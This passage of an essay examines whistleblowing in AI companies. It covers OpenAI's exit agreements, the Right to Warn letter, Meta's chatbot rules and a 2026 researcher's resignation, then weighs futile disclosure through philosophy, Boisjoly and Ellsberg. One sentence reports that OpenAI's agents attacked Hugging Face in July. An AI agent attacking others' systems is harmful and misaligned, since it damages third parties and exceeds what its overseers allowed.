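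Six days later, Vox published an investigation by Kelsey Piper. OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign such lifelong promises or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from revealing that the agreements existed. Everyone who left earlier had apparently signed, so nobody could discuss the terms until someone refused. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the story. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not take back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then promised to drop the clause from its standard exit agreements and release most former employees from it.

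OpenAI was also under other pressure. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling future systems, had resigned the same week, and Leike had publicly criticised its priorities. The terms may also have been unenforceable, in which case OpenAI may have lost little by giving them up. Even so, the speed of the reversal is hard to explain without Piper's report. She had exposed a written practice that anyone could understand and the company could stop at once, and it hurt employees and recruits whom OpenAI needed.

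On June 4, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- Stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of the company over risks.
- Create an anonymous process for raising concerns.
- Support a culture of open criticism.
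- Refrain from retaliating against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request was a version of graduated escalation. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public.

The letter brought no change as quick as the reversal over the shares. OpenAI's spokeswoman agreed that debate about the risks was important and pointed to the company's existing anonymous hotline, but she did not commit the company to the four requests. Google did not respond to reporters. Anthropic later disclosed that it had been removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements since June 1, three days before the letter appeared. The earlier publicity about OpenAI is therefore more likely than the letter to have caused that change.

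AIWI credits the case with influencing Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill and California's SB 53, which became law 15 months after the letter. But an earlier California bill had already included whistleblower protection. The letter may have helped legislators see why such protection was needed, but they would probably have considered it anyway. Many companies were slow to follow, and in January 2026 an independent safety index still gave Meta and xAI a score of zero on disclosing whether their agreements restrict whistleblowing about safety.

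### Meta's chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved, allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters did not identify who supplied the document, so readers can't be sure that an insider leaked it.

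Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passages erroneous. It had removed them earlier that month, after Reuters asked about them but before Reuters published the story. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the story, and within two weeks 44 attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies. By the end of August, Meta had said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In September, the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots.

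Other events contributed to the later responses. In April, the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex with users who said they were children, and parents were suing other chatbot companies. Meta restricted some sexual role-play on minors' accounts but dismissed the newspaper's tests as contrived, an objection it could not make to its own written rules. Someone who can show both what a product does and what the company decided will usually have a better story.

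The engineer's schedule is that kind of evidence, since it records a decision. But a skipped technical test is much less shocking than a rule about children, and most readers won't know what the test was for. Her strongest story is probably that a company promised the public a safety check and then cancelled it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction By 2030*. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) counted 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation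 statement had received.

Coxon revealed no documents or broken rules. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. His main warning was a disputed forecast. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun had considered such fears overhyped during the 2024 arguments over AI regulation.

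However, part of Coxon's statement was easy to check. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A reporter can ask researchers whether they believe this, even though the reporter can't verify the forecast itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe.

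Readers also had some evidence that Coxon was sincere, because he had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested. He did still have shares in OpenAI. Kokotajlo had also put money at risk. A personal sacrifice like this can reduce the suspicion that a warning is marketing, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published a plan for the industry. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ. Coxon had suggested much stronger measures, including agreements between rival companies to slow down and a temporary ban on certain advances, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

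Congress also reacted quickly. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, requested a special House session on AI, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*, while the Democrat Ted Lieu called for the AI Kill Switch Act to pass as soon as possible. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the posts with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. But Lieu's bill had not become law by December.

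It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had then signed a letter calling for a slowdown. KJZZ reports that the attack contributed to his resignation, so the same events may have prompted both his statement and the companies' promises. Amodei's plan may also have been in preparation before Coxon posted. Most plausibly, Coxon brought forward announcements the companies were already considering and introduced the debate to many people who had missed it. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he acknowledged his resignation alone would not slow the race.

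Posting in his own name suited Coxon because he was mainly offering his own judgement. A reporter's checks could not have made that judgement much more reliable, and he had no secret details for an editor to remove. The engineer has more reason to use a reporter because her document should be authenticated and some of its details should be withheld. She is also unlikely to reach as many people as Coxon did, since few resignation posts get nearly that much attention.

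### The costs of publicity

Publicity tends to remove qualifications. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, clarified that Coxon had claimed the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressures on it, not that it was fake. Hubinger's estimate covered "the next decade", but paddo's summary changed this to "this decade", which moves the date from about 2036 to about 2030. Hubinger had also stressed that current models pose relatively little risk, but the shorter versions left this out.

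The engineer can limit this problem because her main claim fits in a sentence. She should give the reporter that sentence in writing and add that she does not know whether the model is dangerous. She can also offer to check the technical passages before publication, though some outlets will refuse. If a concern takes several pages to explain, a safety institute or committee staff will probably understand it better than newspaper readers will.

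Public attention also fades, which is a greater problem for someone who wants a law than for someone who wants a test within a month. A story can have a lasting effect if it prompts an investigation or leads the company to make a promise that reporters can check later. The FTC's inquiry into chatbots did not depend on Meta staying in the headlines. Interest in AI has also outlasted a single news cycle, since it still mattered to many voters in November, two months after Coxon resigned.

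People may also judge a warning by which political side takes it up. Liberal and conservative commentators both responded to Coxon's warning, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills* (Gilmour, 2026). The Republican senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's posts highly concerning, and Bernie Sanders gave a similar warning from the left. But this shared concern has not produced agreement about what to do, and Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills later that month.

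Critics can also dismiss a warning because of who is behind it. Goldman's report describes complaints that much of the research on dangers from advanced AI gets its funding from groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives much attention to risks of human extinction. The engineer can make both reactions less likely by reporting what her company did and leaving the choice of remedy to others, because people who disagree about regulation can still agree that a company should keep its promises.

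Colleagues may be punished for a story they had nothing to do with. A news report set off the leak investigation that ended with OpenAI dismissing three safety researchers. An anonymous source protects herself partly by leaving her employer with several suspects. Coxon spared his colleagues suspicion by signing his posts, but he had already resigned. If the engineer wants to keep her job and stay anonymous, she should at least avoid giving the reporter anything that points to a particular colleague. She should also consider what she will do if the company accuses someone else.

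The law protects her much less if she talks to a reporter than if she talks to an official. Federal labour law protects most non-supervisory employees who speak publicly with or on behalf of colleagues about their pay and working conditions, which might cover a complaint about exit agreements. It probably does not cover a complaint about a skipped test whose main risk is to the public. Resigning would not free her to speak, because confidentiality agreements usually still apply after an employee leaves. Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise OpenAI but said he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining.

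She can regain some protection by also reporting to an official. If she reasonably believes that skipping the test broke the law, she could send the schedule to California's Attorney General before the reporter contacts her employer. The company could not lawfully punish her for that report, but it might still claim it fired her for talking to the press. The reporter could then ask the Attorney General's office what it intends to do about the skipped test, which would make the complaint harder to ignore.

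## Disclosure that cannot change the outcome

An engineer who might still get a test reinstated has a good reason to tell someone. Other insiders learn of a danger too late, or know that nobody who would listen has the power to act, but may still feel they ought to speak. Whether they should depends partly on what they mean by "it would make no difference", which people say in at least four different situations.

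### Four kinds of futility

A disclosure may be unable to prevent any harm. Suppose the engineer's company released its model for anyone to download and then went bankrupt. Nobody can recall the copies, users can't protect themselves, and no other developer would change its testing after seeing the schedule. If she speaks, the only effect will be that people learn the company exposed them to an untested model.

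In other cases, disclosure has a small chance of a large effect. Suppose the release is tomorrow morning, and a prosecutor would have to get an emergency order from a judge overnight to delay it. The engineer puts the chance of that at one in a thousand. If a delay is worth 100 points, as before, the expected benefit is 0.1, too little to outweigh even 1 point of harm. If the missing test concerned biological weapons and a delay were worth 10,000, the expected benefit would be 10.

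A disclosure can also come too late to prevent one harm but in time to prevent others. Suppose a model has been released and nobody can recall it, but the company plans to release a successor in six months. Disclosure can't make the current model safer, but it might get the test run on the next one.

Finally, a disclosure may have an effect only when combined with other people's. Perhaps the Attorney General will open an inquiry once 20 of the company's employees have sent credible warnings. The engineer's letter would achieve nothing alone, but neither would any of the other 19.

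Disclosure is strictly futile only for the engineer at the bankrupt company. Someone who has complained for months without result can easily believe it is futile for her too. Before concluding that, she should check whether her company has another model coming and whether colleagues have the same complaint.

### The argument against speaking anyway

The case against a strictly futile disclosure is short:

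1. Disclosure harms people other than the insider, such as colleagues who come under suspicion.
2. Harming other people is wrong unless a benefit compensates for it.
3. A futile disclosure brings no benefit.
4. A futile disclosure is therefore wrong.

This goes further than De George's condition about success, which limits only the duty to go public, not the permission to do so. It is consistent with the formula for expected gain, which gives the press −12, the safety institute −1 and silence 0 when disclosure does no good to offset its harm.

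The first premise is sometimes false, since a sealed statement left with a lawyer harms hardly anyone. But an insider who wants people to hear what she knows will usually do some harm, so she has to challenge the second or third premise. She could challenge the third by pointing to an overlooked benefit, though this helps only if the benefit outweighs the harm. Or she could reject the second by giving a reason to speak that doesn't depend on benefits, which could hold even if she is certain that nothing good will follow.

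### Fighting back without hope

Philosophers have had much the same argument about self-defence. Many accept a success condition, under which force against an attacker is justified only if it has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) describes two cases that challenge this condition. In one, from the philosopher Helen Frowe, a woman breaks a rapist's wrist, knowing that she cannot stop the attack. The other is the Warsaw ghetto uprising of April 1943, whose fighters knew that they were almost certain to die. The success condition seems to imply that the woman and the fighters acted wrongly, which hardly anyone believes.

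Daniel Statman tries to keep the condition by changing what counts as success. In his view, victims who cannot save their lives or bodies may be defending their honour instead. Resisting shows that they are not objects for someone else to use, even though the physical attack goes on, so he thinks such acts "necessarily succeed". But a condition that every act of resistance meets doesn't rule anything out. The requirement that a disclosure be likely to be effective has the same weakness if an insider aims only to make a statement.

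Hereth instead objects that if victims lose their honour by not resisting, Statman's view insults the many who did not resist, and if they keep it either way, they did not need to hurt anyone to protect it. Joseph Bowen similarly asks why violence would be the least harmful way to affirm one's honour. *Defending Honor and Beyond* (2018) concludes that what Frowe calls a defence of honour has expressive value but does not really defend anything.

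The objection about less harmful alternatives applies strongly to disclosure. If the engineer at the bankrupt company wants to show that she does not accept what happened, she can tell her former managers so or refuse to work with them again, without a news story that puts her colleagues under suspicion.

The woman in Frowe's case hurts her attacker, but a news story hurts not only the executives who cancelled the test but also colleagues who opposed them. War is a closer comparison in this respect. *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success* (2014) explains that just war theory explicitly requires a reasonable prospect of success, whereas the prevailing view allows individuals to defend themselves even when their prospects are poor. The chapter connects the stricter rule for war to assumptions about political authority. One plausible reason for the rule is that leaders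 who start a hopeless war sacrifice the lives of people who had no say. An insider does something similar to her colleagues on a far smaller scale, so she needs a better prospect of success to justify harming them than to justify embarrassing the executives.

John Rawls makes a related distinction in his theory of civil disobedience. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, he stresses that the theory covers only a nearly just society. He first asks whether protesters have a right to break the law, and then whether using that right would be wise. People with a serious grievance may be within their rights and still act unwisely, for instance if they only provoke the majority into harsh retaliation. On this approach, a futile disclosure that harms nobody but the engineer would at worst be unwise, but if it also harms other people, she has to ask whether she may do it at all.

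### Complicity and Roger Boisjoly

Michael Davis thinks the usual conditions fit actual whistleblowers badly, partly because most whistleblowers fail to prevent the harm they warn about. He therefore proposed his complicity theory, using Roger Boisjoly as his test case.

Boisjoly was an expert on rocket seals at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's boosters. According to *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020), he alerted management to problems with the rubber O-ring seals as early as January 1985, and several shuttles then flew without a fix. The night before the launch of Challenger in January 1986, he and other engineers argued against it. A seal failed and all seven crew members died. Chapman University's *Those who encounter wrongdoing face tough ethical choices* uses Boisjoly's warnings to show that whistleblowing can be "tragically ineffective". Boisjoly later told the presidential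 commission investigating the disaster that top managers at NASA and Thiokol had known about the seal problems and had agreed to launch against the engineers' recommendation.

Boisjoly's testimony could not save the Challenger crew, but Davis argues that it was still justified, because keeping quiet would have made him complicit in a further wrong. The commission was trying to establish what had happened, and an evasive answer from the company's own expert would have helped to falsify the record.

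Avoiding complicity is a reason to act even when acting brings no benefit. Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, someone keener will take the job, so refusing would not make the weapons less likely and might make them more likely. Many people still think he has a good reason to refuse, because he would then not be doing the work himself. An engineer whose employer could easily replace her has the same reason to stop working on a model she thinks is dangerous.

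Boisjoly's testimony, however, is a poor example of speaking without any hope of a benefit. Davis himself concedes that falsifying such an important record is a harm of a kind, and honest testimony helped to prevent it. The shuttle was also going to fly again. NASA redesigned the joint before flights resumed in September 1988, so Boisjoly was in the position of the engineer whose company has a successor model on the way. (His personal contribution is harder to judge, because his colleague Allan McDonald had already told the commission that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.)

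The engineer's obligations also depend on what would end her complicity. Before the release, she can stop contributing by refusing the work or resigning, but that doesn't remove the code she has already written, so she may feel she should also report what she knows to somebody who might act on it. After the bankruptcy, her work supports no new wrong unless her silence keeps a lie going. She has to answer honestly if an investigator asks whether the company ran the test, but avoiding complicity hardly requires her to call a newspaper if nobody asks.

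### Whether people have a right to know

The bankrupt company told its users it would run the test, and they still believe it did. Perhaps they have a right to know that it didn't, even if they can't act on it.

Doctors face a similar question when they find an illness they can't treat. Some reasons for telling the patient are practical, since she may want to make a will, see her family or refuse painful treatment. But if she asked and the doctor lied, most people would think he had wronged her even if the truth would not have changed how she spent her remaining months. The facts concern her own life, and he would be deciding for her what she may know about it.

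This intuition partly reflects the period in which it was common. In Donald Oken's 1961 survey, about 90% of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In a similar survey of American doctors in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Better treatments may explain some of the change, but respect for patients' choices had also grown.

The doctor can ask his patient how much she wants to hear and then tell her privately, but the engineer can't ask millions of users, and whatever she tells them also reaches people who might misuse the model. The doctor also has a diagnosis, while the engineer knows only that nobody ran the test, so she might frighten people about a model that is safe.

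Her company also has a more direct duty to explain itself than she does, because it made the promise and created the risk. But a bankrupt company won't correct its statement. If she helped build the model and is the only one willing to tell its users the truth, it seems reasonable that part of the duty has passed to her.

The broken promise makes the right to know much stronger here, because we generally blame people more for leaving others with a false belief they created than for failing to volunteer a fact. An engineer whose company had never mentioned the test would have a weaker case, closer to that of a doctor whose patient has asked nothing.

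Democratic arguments for disclosure do not fully apply to the bankrupt company. Delmas values justified leaks partly because they better inform public deliberation, which is most useful when people still have something to decide. The right to know seems to hold even when nothing is left to decide, because it rests on what the company did to its users. But that right is not absolute. It can justify telling people in one sentence that the company skipped the test, despite some harm to the reputations of those responsible, but not explaining how the test works, since that would add to the danger without making the correction more honest.

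### A record for later

Even when a disclosure can't prevent a harm, somebody may use it later. A court might use it to award compensation, a legislature might use it to learn how the company made its decision, and investors might hesitate to back the same executives again. These are all benefits, so the defence based on a record rejects the third premise. The engineer has to show that these benefits are likely and large enough to outweigh the harm from disclosing.

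Some people also believe that wrongdoers deserve blame whether or not blaming them improves anything. That would be a reason to disclose even when disclosure cannot change the outcome. It supports giving the evidence to a court or regulator that can hear the executives' side, because a newspaper story may blame the wrong people.

A record needs a keeper and an eventual reader, but it doesn't need a large audience now. In the Warsaw ghetto, the historian Emanuel Ringelblum and his colleagues collected diaries, posters and reports on what the Germans were doing, and buried them in metal boxes and milk cans. Ringelblum did not survive the war. Searchers recovered one part of the archive in 1946 and another in 1950, and historians still depend on it. The archivists wanted to be remembered, as the fighters did, and they pursued this without harming anyone.

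For the engineer, this might mean leaving a dated statement and the schedule with a lawyer or sending them to the Attorney General. Either would do little harm, so even a modest chance that someone will need the documents could be enough to justify it. Disclosures that look futile often have later effects of this kind. But a record is useless if the disaster leaves nobody to read it, so an insider who expects human extinction can't justify her disclosure by what later investigators will learn, except in the scenarios where she is wrong.

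### Warnings that only work together

Suppose 20 warnings would trigger an inquiry, and the engineer doesn't know how many of her colleagues will send one. Each of them could reason that a single warning won't matter, and then nobody would send one.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers this kind of reasoning by imagining a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 have no effect on how many chickens the farm raises, and the other one leads to 25 more. A shopper who doesn't know the count therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing suffering to 25 birds. The expected effect is suffering for one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale.

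Suppose the total number of warnings, including the engineer's, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Her warning has a 1% chance of being decisive, because it changes the outcome only if the total is exactly 20. With 19 or fewer there is no inquiry, and with 21 or more there would have been one without her. If the inquiry is worth 500 points, her warning has an expected value of 5 points, which justifies a discreet letter that does 1 point of harm but not a news story that does 12.

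The 1% depends on how little she knows about how many others will write. Her chance of sending the decisive letter would be 10% if she had reason to think that between 15 and 24 others would write, with each number equally likely, and zero if she was sure that no more than ten would. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan's kind of reply. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes one of his points, that someone who knows about the buffers in a supply chain may be confident that she is far from any threshold. An insider who knows that an office ignores most of its mail should be similarly cautious about assuming an average chance.

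Budolfson also argues, as Nefsky reports in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, that a driver whose emissions cross some threshold has made no real difference if another driver would have crossed it a moment later. This is less of a problem for warnings with a deadline. If the twentieth letter has to arrive before Friday's release, the engineer's letter isn't redundant just because someone else would have written on Monday.

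Julia Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, has two objections to relying on the chance that one person's act will make a difference. She argues that in some cases there is no such chance, and that in others it is so tiny that for practical purposes the act won't make a difference. Her main example comes from Derek Parfit. Ten thousand people in a desert are painfully thirsty, and ten thousand others can each add a pint of water to a cart that will supply them equally. One extra pint gives each sufferer an extra drop, which nobody can feel. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, notes that Kagan and others think denying that such cases have thresholds leads to paradox, while Nefsky thinks their arguments fail.

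That dispute matters less for the Attorney General's inquiry, because he either opens it or doesn't, so some letter must be the one that changes his decision. Nefsky's point about tiny chances is more serious, because if a million people sign a petition, the chance that one signature changes the result may be worth less than the minute it takes to sign. She says her problem extends to petitions and protests.

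Nefsky's own solution is to separate helping from making a difference. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* states Nefsky's condition for when an act that could be part of what causes an outcome could also help to bring it about. It could help if and only if, at the time of the act, the outcome might fail to occur at least partly because too few people acted in that way. Nefsky's example of an act that doesn't help is paying for a parking meter to run past six o'clock, although parking is free from six. The officer sees the later time and writes no ticket, so the payment is among the causes of the driver not getting a ticket, but a lack of money in the meter could never have led to one.

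On this view, the engineer's letter could help as long as the Attorney General hasn't decided whether to open an inquiry and might not open one if he receives too few warnings. She doesn't have to believe that hers will be the 20th letter. If he has already decided to open an inquiry, or never would, her letter makes no difference. The account therefore doesn't help the engineer at the bankrupt company.

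Fanciullo tests Nefsky's account by replacing the other people in the desert with a single machine that will release either 9,999 pints or nothing. Adding a pint then seems pointless, yet Nefsky's conditions still appear to hold. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't act, so the relief can't fail through a lack of acts. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines with a pint each, and doubts that replacing people with machines could remove the reason to contribute. Asker argues that the account also falls short of standards Nefsky sets for rival views, including that they supply a weighty reason.

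The question of weight matters most to an insider. With Kagan's method, the engineer can value her letter at 5 points and compare that with the harm. On Nefsky's account, she has a reason to write but no obvious way to decide whether it justifies hurting a colleague. Nefsky also regards the resulting duties as imperfect, meaning that people have to contribute enough over time but not on every occasion. That works well for driving or flying, but most insiders face only one serious disclosure in a career, and a duty that allows exceptions may allow them to skip it.

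Some philosophers say that people should add their water to express solidarity with the thirsty. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) replies that holding up a supportive banner would express it just as well, so solidarity can't explain why anyone should give up the water. Similarly, an engineer who wants to show solidarity with worried colleagues could sign a statement of support without sending anyone the schedule.

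Insiders can also remove much of the uncertainty by coordinating. A lawyer could hold signed warnings and send them all to the Attorney General once 20 have arrived. Nobody would then take the risk of sending a warning when too few others had signed, and each of the 20 warnings would be necessary. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, similarly connects people who have named the same perpetrator. Coordination may also help once many people are already protesting. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), warned that civil disobedience becomes less effective when too many groups engage in it, and suggested that minorities form an alliance to regulate its overall level. However, each colleague an employee approaches might tell the company.

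### Daniel Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg's leak is a hard case because it was famous but did little, at least directly, to achieve his goal of ending the Vietnam War. Ellsberg was a military analyst who had worked on the Pentagon's secret history of the war, which showed that several administrations had misled the public. He began copying the history in October 1969.

Ellsberg tried Congress first. In November 1969 he gave part of the study to J. William Fulbright, who opposed the war and chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright asked the Defense Secretary for the study, was refused, and did not make his copy public. In January 1971 Ellsberg approached Senator George McGovern, an antiwar presidential candidate, who seemed interested but then declined. Either senator could probably have read the papers into the record without legal risk, as Gravel did that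 June, so Ellsberg's problem was finding a legislator willing to do it.

The *New York Times* began publishing the papers on June 13, 1971. The government obtained a court order halting publication, which the Supreme Court lifted on June 30. The ruling greatly strengthened the press's protection against such orders. This was one of the leak's clearest effects, though Ellsberg had meant to end the war.

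The war went on for another year and a half, and American bombing of North Vietnam intensified in 1972. The United States signed a peace agreement in January 1973, but it had been withdrawing troops since 1969. In May 1971, a month before the first story, Gallup had already found that 61% of Americans thought sending troops had been a mistake. Trust in government hardly changed at first. In the American National Election Studies, the share of people who trusted the government to do what is right most of the time was 54% in 1970 and 53% in 1972. It fell to 36% only in 1974, after the Watergate scandal.

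The leak did contribute to that scandal. President Nixon's aides set up a unit to deal with leaks, and in September 1971 it organised a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Two of the men who ran the burglary later planned the Watergate break-in, and Nixon resigned in August 1974. This may have been the leak's largest effect, but Ellsberg could not have foreseen it when he chose the *Times*.

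Given what Ellsberg knew in 1971, leaking the Pentagon Papers had a small chance of a very large effect. The study stopped in 1968 and revealed nothing about Nixon's own plans, so it was less likely to change them. The 1968 cutoff also limited the harm, and Ellsberg reduced it further by withholding the volumes on peace negotiations from the newspaper. The public's right to know is a stronger justification for the leak. Americans were fighting and paying for the war on the basis of their government's false statements, and they could use the truth in the coming presidential election.

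Ellsberg later regretted waiting. He started work at the Pentagon in August 1964, the month Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf resolution authorising the escalation, and he saw documents that contradicted the administration's account. Ellsberg said that Senator Wayne Morse told him in 1971 that the resolution would never have left committee if senators had seen those documents at the time. Morse was one of only two senators who voted against it, so he may have overestimated his colleagues. Still, the same kind of evidence would have had a better chance of changing the outcome before the escalation than seven years into it, so when an insider correctly judges that disclosure is futile, it may be futile only because she has already waited.

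### Which recipient each reason supports

These reasons lead to different recipients, so an insider who can't change the outcome still has to know why she wants to speak.

| Reason for speaking | Does it depend on a benefit? | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding complicity | No | Resignation, a private report to an official, or an honest answer to an investigator |
| Expressing disapproval or solidarity | No | Usually a resignation or a statement that reveals nothing confidential |
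| People's right to know what a company did to them | Not entirely | The people affected, which for a widely used model means the public |
| A record for later blame and reform | Mostly | A regulator, a court or a lawyer who will keep it |
| A small chance of a large effect | Yes | Whoever is most likely to bring the effect about, at an acceptable cost |
| Helping other warnings to succeed | Yes | The recipient that is collecting the other warnings |

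The most common mistake is probably to justify disclosing to one recipient with a reason that only supports disclosing to another. An engineer may feel, rightly, that she can't be part of what her company is doing, and conclude that she must talk to a reporter. But she could end her part in it by resigning and reporting the matter privately, so going to the reporter needs a separate justification. She might also tell herself that she has done her duty by leaving the schedule with a lawyer, although the people who relied on the company's promise still don't know that the company broke it.

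At the bankrupt company, she could give the schedule to the lawyer or the Attorney General, in case anyone needs it. She could also tell the public, in a short statement, that the company promised a safety test but released the model without running it, and that she doesn't know what the test would have found. She would have to accept some harm to the people responsible for the decision. If even that statement would put an innocent colleague's career at risk, the right to know seems too weak to justify publishing it yet, because users who can't act on the truth lose little by learning it after the colleague is safe.
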